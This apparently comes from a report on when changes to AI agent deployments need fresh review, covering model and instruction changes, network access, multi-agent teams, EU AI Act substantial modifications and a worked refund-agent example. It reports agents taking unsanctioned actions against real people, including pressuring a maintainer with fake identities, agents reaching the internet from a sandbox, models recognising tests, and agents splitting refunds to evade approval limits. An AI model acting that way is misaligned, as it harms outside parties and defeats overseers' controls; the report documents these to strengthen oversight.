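IMDA also suggests three levels of review, but it sorts changes mainly by type. Minor changes, such as refined prompts, may get a lighter review. Material changes, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full governance review, and critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment. Sorting changes by type is quicker than answering questions about each one, but a change classed as minor can have a serious effect.

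The next table applies the questions to eight common changes.

| Change | Example at the shop | Main concern | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | The next version of the same model | Earlier tests measured a different model | Retest every action class |
| New instructions | A reworded rule about deleting databases | The new wording may drop a limit | Log a spelling correction; retest a changed limit |
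| New tool | The help-desk connection | New actions and new data | Review in full |
| Network access | The open web instead of five listed sites | More ways for attacks to get in and data to get out | Review in full |
| Production data | Real orders replace the made-up ones | Mistakes now harm customers | Review in full |
| Higher volume | 24 tasks a day instead of 12 | Reviewers have half as long for each task | Retest the reviewers |
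| Unattended running | Overnight jobs | Nobody can press stop | Review in full |
| Several agents | A manager agent and eight coding agents | Tests of one agent may not predict what a team does | Review in full |

### A new model or new instructions

Replacing the model doesn't change the agent's permissions. It matters most where the record relies on the model's behaviour rather than on software. The sandbox keeps live passwords away from any model, but an assumption that the agent won't try to deceive anyone may no longer hold when the model changes.

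AISI measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. To see their full ability, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In July 2026, it found that agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

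AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models. It admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

Results differed widely between models under the same permissive conditions. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%) and none of the other five models' 44 runs. These figures are rough because the runs weren't independent, as some agents reused material that an earlier agent had left online, and because an error in some task descriptions made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI reports no matching runs with the internet off or the safeguards on, so this test can't show how much each condition contributed.

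A newer model can also be safer, though a retest may exaggerate the improvement. When AISI replayed the scenario in an October follow-up, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a strict rule for banks. If the supplier changes the model version, the bank suspends the agent at once and restores it only after it passes a new set of tests, with no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk tiers. Because a supplier may release a new version without telling the bank, software checks the version every hour for the riskiest agents. For the shop, retesting every action class before switching to a new version should be enough, provided software enforces its important limits. If a limit depends on the model's good behaviour, the shop needs a full review.

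The model behind Claude Code's reviewer can also change, because Anthropic can set it from its own servers. A session normally keeps the same reviewer model once it has validated it, but a later session may use a different one. A customer who measured the reviewer's miss rate in October therefore shouldn't assume it still applies in December.

Sources disagree about how to treat changes to an agent's instructions. IMDA gives prompt refinements as its example of a minor change, while Narayanan and Nagaraj would rerun all the validation tests after any change to an agent's standing instructions. Both rules fail in some cases. A developer tidying the shop's instruction file might remove the sentence "delete only databases that you created in this session". Yang and colleagues found that reviewer models miss far fewer unauthorised actions when the instructions state such limits, so losing that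 one sentence could undo much of the protection. But rerunning all the tests can take days, which isn't justified when the only change is a corrected spelling mistake.

The shop could run a short automated test after every change to the file and have a person review any edit that affects a limit. It could also use a safeguard from Narayanan and Nagaraj, who store a hash of the approved instructions and compare it with the instructions in use. If the two differ, the software suspends the agent, which catches edits made without telling anyone.

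### Network access and production data

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It depends on assumptions about the system's surroundings, and an assumption in one of OpenAI's safety cases failed on 20 September 2026. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run gained access to the public internet and reached a chatbot there. The safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

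OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system against further attacks. The pause ended on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

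The pause shows how much work can depend on one condition, though it doesn't measure how dangerous the access was. The record should therefore state that condition in a form that someone can test. For example, software can check "The sandbox can reach only these five sites", but "Limited network access" is too vague to test.

A condition can also be wrong from the start. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests because they had internet access by accident. No developer would have filled in a change form for that, since nobody had decided to change anything. Each morning, the shop's software could therefore try to open an unlisted website from inside the sandbox and keep the agent off if the page loads.

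Production data can make an agent's commands riskier even when the commands stay the same. The shop's agent is allowed to delete its test database in the hands-off mode because the orders in it are made up. If a developer fills the database with real orders to reproduce a customer's problem, the same deletion could destroy the only copy of her corrections, and a leak would expose names and addresses. The answers in the mode table would then be wrong because they were based on made-up orders.

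Data can also become unsuitable as it ages. IMDA describes an agent from Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, that answers security questionnaires using a client's policies and certificates. During early development, the agent gave inaccurate answers when it drew on expired documents. The company added version numbers and expiry dates so that the agent would use only current documents.

### Higher volume and unattended running

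If the shop's agent took on 24 tasks a day instead of 12, its two reviewers would have five minutes for each task instead of ten. The model, the tools and the approval rule would not change, but the review before release would be weaker. The shop should measure the reviewers' catch rate at the faster pace before accepting the extra work, or give them more time.

Higher volume can also raise the worst possible loss. If the agent that pays suppliers made 400 payments a day instead of 200, its worst possible loss over five working days would double to $1 million, which would call for a full review.

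When the agent runs unattended, nobody can interrupt it, and jobs usually get longer. Suppose each command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. A job of 15 commands then has about a 0.15% chance of causing harm, while a job of 1,500 commands has about a 14% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁵⁰⁰). Tests with only short jobs would probably not reveal this higher risk.

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model it trained for long tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that limited use by staff produced failures that existing tests hadn't covered. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. It attributes the added risk to persistence, since a model that keeps trying has more opportunities to do something unwanted. The shop's review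 of overnight jobs should therefore include tests that last as long as the jobs will.

### From one agent to several

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams of agents were often less safe than a single agent, even though team members can check one another. They compared one Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, who each built one part. All the agents in a team used the same model.

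In one task, agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers made it impossible to meet both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. That would cost at least $108,000, over the $100,000 budget. In the other task, the agents had to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation but also attracted readers.

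The table shows how many percentage points the team's safety score was below the single agent's. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught. For news, it is the share of recommended articles that aren't misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12–17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12–17 |

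Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, therefore doesn't show how a team of agents running the same model will behave.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. In the sepsis task, coders responsible for one part were less likely to test the finished software or repair a harm they noticed. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The difference fell to about four points when the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the news task less well. All the models were Anthropic's, and the goals conflicted by design, so ordinary coding work may show smaller gaps.

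Group chat and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system. But the lead could modify any file, so if the shop added one, its review would have to cover that agent's wider permissions.

### Changes that arise during a run

A developer can hold back a new tool until the review is finished, but a change that arises during a run may take effect before anyone has considered it. The software therefore has to respond without waiting for a person. A sensible default is to let the software reduce the agent's autonomy during a run and leave any increase to a person.

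Coding sessions last long enough for risks to change. Khan and Kumar K S found that 19 of their 45 sessions spanned more than 24 hours. When one session reused another's work, the median gap between them was 8.8 days. The agent was probably idle for some of that time, but a colleague can still change a database while the agent is idle.

Claude Code handles several such changes in auto mode. Suppose the agent in the shipping repair adds a second online repository as a destination for the shop's code. Only the working folder and the repositories set up when the session started count as trusted, so the reviewer model treats the new one as external. Before version 2.1.200, it also treated repositories added during the session as trusted, so an agent could in effect extend its own list of safe destinations.

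Network approvals also expire. If the reviewer allows a connection to a site, Claude Code reuses that decision until new content enters the conversation, then checks the site again. The new content might be a web page containing a prompt injection, and a connection that was harmless before could now send the shop's code to an attacker. If the user changes the mode or the rules, Claude Code discards all its saved network decisions.

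When the user leaves auto mode, Claude Code restores the broad permissions it suspended when the user entered it, such as a rule that allows every Python command. A developer with such a rule who switches from auto to Manual to be more careful may therefore find that Python commands now run without review.

None of these checks would detect that a colleague had loaded real orders into the test database. The shop would need its own check, such as a search for real email addresses before each job and again before any deletion. If the search found one, the software would block the deletion and alert a developer.

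### Reviewing too much and too little

A team that reviewed every update in full, instead of judging which changes need a review, would soon fall behind. Claude Code went from version 2.1.283 on 25 September to 2.1.337 on 4 December, which is up to 54 updates in ten weeks. At two days each, 54 reviews would take 108 working days, but ten weeks contain only 50.

Ignoring routine updates isn't safe either, because some change what the agent may do. Since version 2.1.211, for instance, auto mode by default lets the agent upload changes to almost any branch of the repository it is working in, while earlier versions allowed fewer branches. After each update, the shop can automatically test all 42 settings in its mode table and involve a person only when a result has changed.

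Automatic monitoring can cause the same overload. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose software that compares an agent's recent reasoning with the reasoning that testers approved. In their simulation, a common way of setting the alarm flagged roughly 90% of the highest-tier agents whose behaviour hadn't changed, because it didn't account for an average of 100 recent runs being noisier than an average of 500 test runs. With a corrected threshold, the monitor flagged all seven agents that had changed and none of the ten that hadn't. This is limited evidence, since the researchers used artificial data and made the change large.

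The opposite error is to let small changes accumulate. Suppose the shop increases the daily load by one task every two weeks. The first increase cuts the review time from ten minutes per task to 9.2, which hardly seems worth a retest. After 12 increases the reviewers have five minutes per task, though no one has approved halving their time. The shop should therefore compare each change with the original record, not with last week's conditions. It can also write a limit into the record, such as a retest at 15 tasks a day, when the review time falls to eight minutes per task.

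A single small change can do damage. IMDA warns that small modifications can cascade as a system becomes more complex, because one agent's output feeds into other agents' work. Suppose one agent reports overcharged orders and another pays the refunds. A developer changes the report from dollars to cents, so a $6 overcharge appears as 600. The unchanged refund agent reads this as dollars and pays the customer $600. Retesting only the reporting agent would not reveal the problem.

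The affected part therefore includes every agent that uses the changed output. Narayanan and Nagaraj keep a map of these dependencies, and when one agent fails its tests, the software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In their simulated bank of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. The rule guarantees this result if the map is complete, but the software can't block an agent whose dependency nobody declared.

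Even with these precautions, a team will misjudge some changes. A full review on a fixed date, or after a set number of logged changes, gives it a chance to find them. Changing one condition at a time also makes problems easier to trace, because there are fewer possible causes to investigate. GovTech first gave coding agents only to its own staff, and is extending them to developers in other government agencies and then to outside contractors. It is adding connections to external tools separately, starting with the design tool Figma.

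### What the agent may do while a review is pending

The agent doesn't always have to stop while a review is pending. What it may do depends on whether the change has already taken effect and whether someone can reverse it.

| Situation | Until the review is finished |
|---|---|
| The change hasn't taken effect | The agent works under the old conditions |
| It has taken effect, but someone can reverse it | The team reverses it, and the agent continues as before |
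| Nobody can reverse it, for example because the supplier has withdrawn the old model | The agent performs only actions that would be harmless if it behaved badly, such as reading files in a sandbox with no network access |
| A limit that the record relied on has failed | The agent stops |

Switching to approval for every action cannot replace the review, because people miss too many dangerous commands. It would also flood the reviewers with requests when they need to investigate the change.

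Investigations of suspected problems need a deadline, because otherwise an agent can keep working indefinitely while under review. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools for OpenAI's training runs and evaluations that must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they have to pause the work. Narayanan and Nagaraj allow more time for mild changes in an agent's reasoning. The agent keeps running while a person investigates, for up to two days in the highest risk tier and 14 in the lowest. If the question is still open after that, the software takes the agent out of service. For a larger change, the software does so immediately.

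The right deadline depends on how much harm a delay could do. A pricing error that overcharges the shop's customers by $4,800 a day would cost them $9,600 over two days and $67,200 over 14. Even an hour may be too long for an agent that can send payments.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, goes further. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Work would stop by default until someone had made the case for continuing. A default stop is a heavy burden for a coding agent in a sandbox, but it is reasonable for an agent whose mistakes nobody could undo.

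The shop can keep its agent working in January while it reviews the help-desk connection, which stays off during the review. When a repair depends on a customer's complaint, a developer reads the complaint, removes the customer's details and copies the rest into the task.

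## What regulators count as a change that needs reassessment

The shop decides for itself whether connecting its coding agent to the help desk calls for a new review, but the EU AI Act sets the test for a company that sells an applicant-ranking tool in the European Union. Under the Act, a "substantial modification" makes a high-risk system a new system, which needs its own conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

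### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

The high-risk rules cover two groups of systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. Annex I covers products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as some medical devices, if AI is the product itself or a safety component of it.

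The shop's coding agent is in neither group. According to Nannini and colleagues' survey of common agents, coding agents mainly have to meet transparency duties, and they must also comply with cybersecurity law if their code goes into certain products. A customer-service agent becomes high-risk if it contributes to credit or insurance decisions.

The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development.

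The rules will apply to systems already on the market by those dates only if their designs change significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool for private companies that goes on sale in June 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules until its vendor significantly changes its design, which gives the vendor a reason to put off improvements. The Act's preamble treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the test for a substantial modification refers to an initial conformity assessment, which the older tool never had.

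### The definition, part by part

According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, a change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

- It happens after the system has gone on the market or into use.
- The provider, usually the company that developed the system, didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

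The high-risk requirements include risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, uses broader wording than the definition. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example. If a vendor moves its recruitment tool to a new operating system and every test gives the same result as before, the move didn't affect compliance and falls outside the definition. The vendor couldn't have known that before testing, so it should run the tests before release and keep the results.

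The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. A tool "for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs" has a narrower purpose than one "for ranking job applicants", even if the software is identical.

The second condition lets a provider prepare for changes. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider set out and assessed at the start and recorded in the technical documentation. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that the results must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A plan that specifies only that the model will keep learning sets no such limits.

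If a change counts as substantial, the provider doesn't have to redo the whole assessment. The Act takes the concept of a substantial change from EU product law, and the Commission's guide to that law says companies needn't repeat tests of parts that the change did not affect.

Providers of most Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The company that would pay for a new assessment is therefore also the first to decide whether a change requires one. Regulators can disagree later, but only if they learn of the change.

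### Human oversight under Article 14

Human oversight is one of the requirements that a change can affect, so the test also applies to autonomy modes. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice unusual behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and bring the system to a safe stop. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

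Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum share of dangerous actions that reviewers must catch. However, a provider would struggle to call its oversight effective if its reviewers missed as many dangerous actions as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

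Suppose a recruitment agent drafts rejection emails, and a recruiter confirms each one. The provider then adds a mode that sends them without confirmation. The model, the tools and the purpose are the same, but nobody can correct a mistaken rejection before the applicant receives it. The change probably affects compliance with Article 14, and Schnurr lists changes to human oversight among those that can alter a system's risk. If the provider had assessed both modes at the start, the second would have been a foreseen change. Providers should therefore assess every mode they expect to offer.

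### A recruitment tool and four changes to it

Schnurr, writing for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, tests the definition on hypothetical cases. In one, a retailer buys a tool that the vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level retail jobs. The HR department then uses it to judge current employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification unless the vendor anticipated them in its initial assessment.

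Because the retailer made the change, it becomes the provider of the modified system and must assess it, which the HR department may not expect. The original vendor must help by supplying information and technical access, but the Act doesn't appear to require the retailer to tell the vendor about the change.

Four smaller changes are harder to judge, and Schnurr doesn't settle whether they need reassessment. The last column of the table lists evidence that could help a company argue that each change was routine.

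| Change | Why it might be substantial | What would support calling it routine |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level retail jobs | An initial assessment that covered the other jobs |
| HR retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | A retraining plan that limits such shifts |
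| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Different people reach the shortlist, although the code is the same | Tests across the full range of settings |
| The vendor replaces the underlying AI model | Accuracy changes significantly | A plan that sets the tests a replacement must pass |

Using the tool for all vacancies is probably a substantial change, because the intended purpose includes the conditions of use, and a profile of a good shelf-stacker is a poor guide to who would run a warehouse well. The argument against is that recruiting managers is still recruitment, so the tool stays within the same entry in Annex III. Schnurr notes that the Act is unclear about expansions of this kind.

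Whether a retrained system needs reassessment depends on whether it stays within limits that the provider set beforehand. Suppose the plan requires the shortlisting rate for women to be at least 90% of the rate for men. The old version shortlists 30% of men and 29% of women, a ratio of 97%. The retrained version shortlists 31% of men and 26% of women, a ratio of 84%. It falls outside the plan, even if it is more accurate overall.

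A vendor can partly prevent the scoring change by letting customers choose only from the range of cut-offs it has tested. If it tested cut-offs between 60 and 80 points but lets customers choose any number up to 100, a retailer that picks 40 is using a setting nobody assessed.

A provider that may later replace the model has what Schnurr calls a strategic choice about how much the initial assessment should cover. A broad assessment takes more work at the start, since the provider has to produce evidence for changes it may never make, but it avoids some reassessments later. Applicants would be worse off if a provider could avoid those reassessments by writing "we may change the model" without specifying any tests.

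Schnurr wants to exclude routine updates from the changes that require reassessment, because companies might otherwise stop improving their systems to avoid a new assessment. Since small updates can add up to a large change, regulators could require periodic checks of their combined effect, though Schnurr would weigh this against the extra work. The series that includes the paper had support or input from companies such as Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from fewer reassessments. The concern is still fair, because companies would fix fewer bugs if a rule made every fix expensive.

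### A planned update that disturbs other systems

In Schnurr's hospital case, a change can follow its plan exactly and still cause harm elsewhere. The hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and System C uses it to set alarm thresholds for patients recovering on the ward. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

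A's vendor recalibrates its model on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the vendors of B and C validated their systems with A's old scores.

For example, suppose C alerts the nurses when a high-risk patient's heart rate passes 110 beats a minute, but waits until 130 for a low-risk patient. The old version of A would have rated an 80-year-old patient high-risk, but the new version rates her low-risk. The new rating may be a better estimate of her chance of surviving surgery, but C's vendor chose the 130 threshold by studying patients the old version rated low-risk, and few of them were 80. When her heart rate reaches 120, C doesn't alert the nurses, and D may suggest sending her home.

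Nobody changed C or D, and A's vendor followed its plan. Schnurr finds it unclear which system the law should treat as modified and who should be responsible. The Act also barely covers how companies in such a chain should notify one another. Before the update goes live, the hospital could run a few hundred past cases through all four systems, once with A's old scores and once with the new ones, and compare the alarms. It can do this only if A's vendor announces the update in advance, so the hospital should require this in the contract.

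### Agents that find new tools while running

When an agent can connect to new tools by itself, the system may change without anyone planning an update. Schnurr includes added tools among the changes that can alter a system's risk. If every new tool required a new assessment, an agent that connected to two a day would need 500 assessments in a year of 250 working days. If new tools never required one, a recruitment agent could begin searching applicants' social media accounts while its vendor still relied on the original assessment.

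The definition could support either result. A vendor could argue that it assessed the agent's ability to find tools, so using that ability doesn't change the agent. A rejected applicant could reply that nobody assessed how the agent ranks people after reading their social media posts. The applicant has the better argument whenever a tool brings in new kinds of data or action, because the agent's accuracy and fairness then depend on something the vendor never tested.

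A workable compromise is to assess kinds of tools instead of individual ones. The vendor could test the agent with calendar services that show only when people are free, then let it connect to any service of that kind. Software outside the model would block all other connections. The limit has to cover data as well as function, because a calendar that shows appointment titles could reveal that an applicant visits a hospital every week.

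General-purpose assistants are harder to fit into the rules because many have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change against. If a company builds a CV filter on top of one, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't alter the assistant. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if HR staff use the assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates but still rank them by hand. An agent might also start comparing candidates as one step in a larger job that nobody thought of as recruitment. Schnurr considers the rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to this case, since no one decided to change the purpose.

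An agent's behaviour can also drift without new tools, for example as it builds up a memory of past tasks. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace such drift. This doesn't rule out agents that adapt. A recruitment agent that keeps notes on successful hires might gradually come to favour graduates of two universities. If the vendor saves each version of the notes and reruns the same 500 test applications every week, it can find out when the preference appeared and restore an earlier version. Without those records, it can't tell whether the agent is still within the vendor's plan. The conclusion is the researchers' own reading of the law, but it follows closely from the definition, because a provider can't compare a change with its plan without knowing what changed.

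Nannini and colleagues found no official guidance on agents in early 2026, and the European Commission's publications since then don't establish which changes require reassessment. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and deal only with whether a system is high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft covers agents that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. That helps a provider work out whether the rules apply to its agent, but not whether giving the agent a new tool requires reassessment. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the existing rules cover agents and describes the Commission's thinking about them as "only preliminary".

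### Medical AI and changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for planned changes. Normally, the manufacturer of a medical device needs the agency's agreement before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one.

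The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled device software divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, tests and their pass marks, and the release of the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another.

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans, and its plan allows retraining on images from new types of scanner. The plan requires a retrained version to detect at least 95% of bleeds and correctly clear at least 90% of healthy scans. A version that scores 96% and 88% fails the second requirement, so the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A version that also detects tumours is outside the plan, however accurate it is, because the plan doesn't mention tumours.

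The EU's exemption for planned changes rests on the same idea, but the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it, while the provider of a recruitment tool in the EU will usually review its own. Outside review takes longer, but it makes a vague plan or an easy test less likely to be accepted. The manufacturer also generally can't get around a failed test by rewriting the plan, since changes to the plan normally need a new submission to the FDA.

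### Operating conditions for automated vehicles

Regulators of automated driving look closely at a system's operational design domain (its declared operating conditions), which can specify areas, road types, speeds, weather and times of day.

In California, manufacturers need a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to offer automated vehicles to the public. The application must describe the operational design domain and identify common conditions, such as snow or fog, in which the vehicle can't drive itself reliably. The manufacturer must also certify that the vehicle is designed so that it can't operate autonomously outside the approved area. Before extending the domain, the manufacturer needs an amended permit. For example, if its permit covers city streets up to 35 miles an hour, it can't start carrying passengers on motorways without an amendment, even if its tests on city streets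 went well.

A boundary based on conditions applies during a trip as well as on paper. If fog comes down, a Level 4 vehicle that can't drive in fog has to bring itself to safety, even if no one at the company has noticed the weather. But the boundary wouldn't catch a faulty software update that made the car worse at driving on streets it was already allowed to use, so the maker needs to test updates too.

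### What other product teams can borrow

None of these laws covers the shop's coding agent, but the shop can use the same three devices: a defined baseline, changes approved in advance with test limits, and a boundary outside which the approval lapses. Its assessment record of 1 December is already a baseline. With the other two, the shop would not have to judge every change from scratch, and it could settle the standard before anyone is in a hurry to release something.

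A short plan could cover the changes that the shop expects most often:

| Planned change | Approved in advance if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | It passes the tests for every action class, and in 300 sandboxed trials with an out-of-date database it never deletes records that someone needs | The shop keeps the old version |
| New documentation site | The site belongs to the maker of software the shop already uses, the agent can only read it, and the list stays at ten sites or fewer | The site stays blocked until a review |
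| Reworded instructions | Every limit in the old file is still there, and the agent obeys each one in 50 trials | The shop keeps the old file |

Changes that aren't in the plan, such as the help-desk connection, still go through the ordinary review.

The boundary can reuse the automatic checks for real customer data in the test database and for access to unlisted sites. The shop's approval could lapse if either check fails, or if neither reviewer is at work. The agent would then save its working copy, start no new commands and wait. It shouldn't be able to restart itself when the condition clears, because someone first needs to find out what happened in the meantime.

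Developers can easily misuse a plan like this unintentionally. Suppose a poor version of the agent has a 10% chance of passing the tests by luck. If developers adjust it repeatedly and submit five poor versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, assuming the results are independent. The shop should therefore limit the number of attempts, keep some test cases hidden from the developers, and record the failures alongside the pass.

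## A worked example of a refund agent and three changes to it

This case and its figures are invented. An online retailer, much larger than the shop in the earlier examples, uses an agent to pay 2,000 refunds a day. Of these, 1,600 are for $50 or less, 360 are for more than $50 and up to $500, and 40 are for more than $500. Nothing the retailer sells costs more than $2,000. The agent reads the order and the customer's messages, applies the refund policy, and returns the money to the card or account used to pay for the order.

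### Four modes for the agent

| Action | Draft only | Approve each | Approve above a limit (here $50) | Run and audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders, messages and the refund policy | Run | Run | Run | Run |
| Write a proposed refund and reply | Run | Run | Run | Run |
| Pay up to $50 | Refuse | Ask | Run | Run |
| Pay more than $50, up to $500 | Refuse | Ask | Ask | Run |
| Pay more than $500 | Refuse | Ask | Ask | Run |
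| Give store credit | Refuse | Ask | Same as a refund of that value | Run |
| Tell the customer about a refund | Refuse | Run, once the payment system confirms it | Run, once the payment system confirms it | Run, once the payment system confirms it |
| Change the account that receives the money | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Anything else, such as turning a request down | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
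| **When a person steps in** | Pays every refund | Before every refund | Before refunds above the limit | The next day, on 100 refunds chosen at random |
| **If no reviewer is there** | Drafts wait | Requests wait | Requests above the limit wait | Refunds continue |

An employee on duty can also stop the agent at any time, in every mode.

Store credit needs its own row because it costs the retailer money too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent could avoid an approval limit by splitting a large refund into several small credits. It recommends requiring approval for paying out value, whatever tool the agent uses. The retailer's software therefore adds up everything the agent has paid or credited on an order and applies the limit to the total. If the agent tried to pay $600 in twelve parts of $50, the second part would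 push the total over the limit and go to a reviewer.

The agent should send the whole case to a person. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that is allowed to refund up to $500. When it receives a claim for $899, it opens a ticket for a billing administrator.

### Reviewers' time and the money at risk

If each case takes a reviewer one minute, the modes compare as follows.

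| Mode | Cases for people each day | Time | Most the agent could pay without review each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 2,000 | 33.3 hours, plus the time to make the payments | $0 |
| Approve each | 2,000 | 33.3 hours | $0 |
| Approve above $50 | 400 | 6.7 hours | 1,600 × $50 = $80,000 |
| Approve above $500 | 40 | 40 minutes | $80,000 + 360 × $500 = $260,000 |
| Run and audit | 100, after payment | 1.7 hours | $260,000 + 40 × $2,000 = $340,000 |

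The retailer currently uses "Approve above a limit", set at $50. Approving every refund would take more than four full-time reviewers. "Run and audit" is cheaper, but if 1% of refunds were wrong, or 20 a day, a sample of 100 would contain one of them on average, and the retailer would already have paid the refunds.

The last column assumes that the agent never pays more than the customer is owed. With a $500 limit, an agent that misread prices could pay $500 on each of the 1,960 unreviewed refunds, or $980,000 in total. The payment software therefore has to refuse any refund larger than the price of the order.

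### Raising the limit to $500

The finance team asks for a $500 limit because it would save six hours of review a day. The agent's actions would stay the same, but the ceiling would more than triple and 360 refunds a day would lose their intervention point, so the change needs a full review.

Suppose these 360 refunds average $200, a minute of review costs $0.50, and reviewers catch half of the wrong refunds the retailer plants. Asking is worthwhile when *p × L × c* exceeds *k*, so review pays for itself if more than 0.5% of these refunds would be wrong: $0.50 ÷ ($200 × 0.5) = 0.005.

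The retailer already has 30 days of logs, in which reviewers judged 10,800 refunds of this size. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such logs can establish before a change. Logs made under a loose rule can often show what a stricter one would have stopped. Predicting the effects of loosening a rule is harder, because logs made under the strict rule don't record what would have happened without it. For example, customers who learn that nobody checks claims below $500 may start making more of them.

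The agent may behave differently too. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent about a control in its instructions, it abandoned tasks more often than predicted from the logs. If the refund agent's instructions mention the $50 limit, the retailer has to test the new wording as well as the new limit.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) notes that a record of approved actions shows only how often the agent fails under review. The firewall agent's clean record had the same weakness.

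### How many clean test runs are enough

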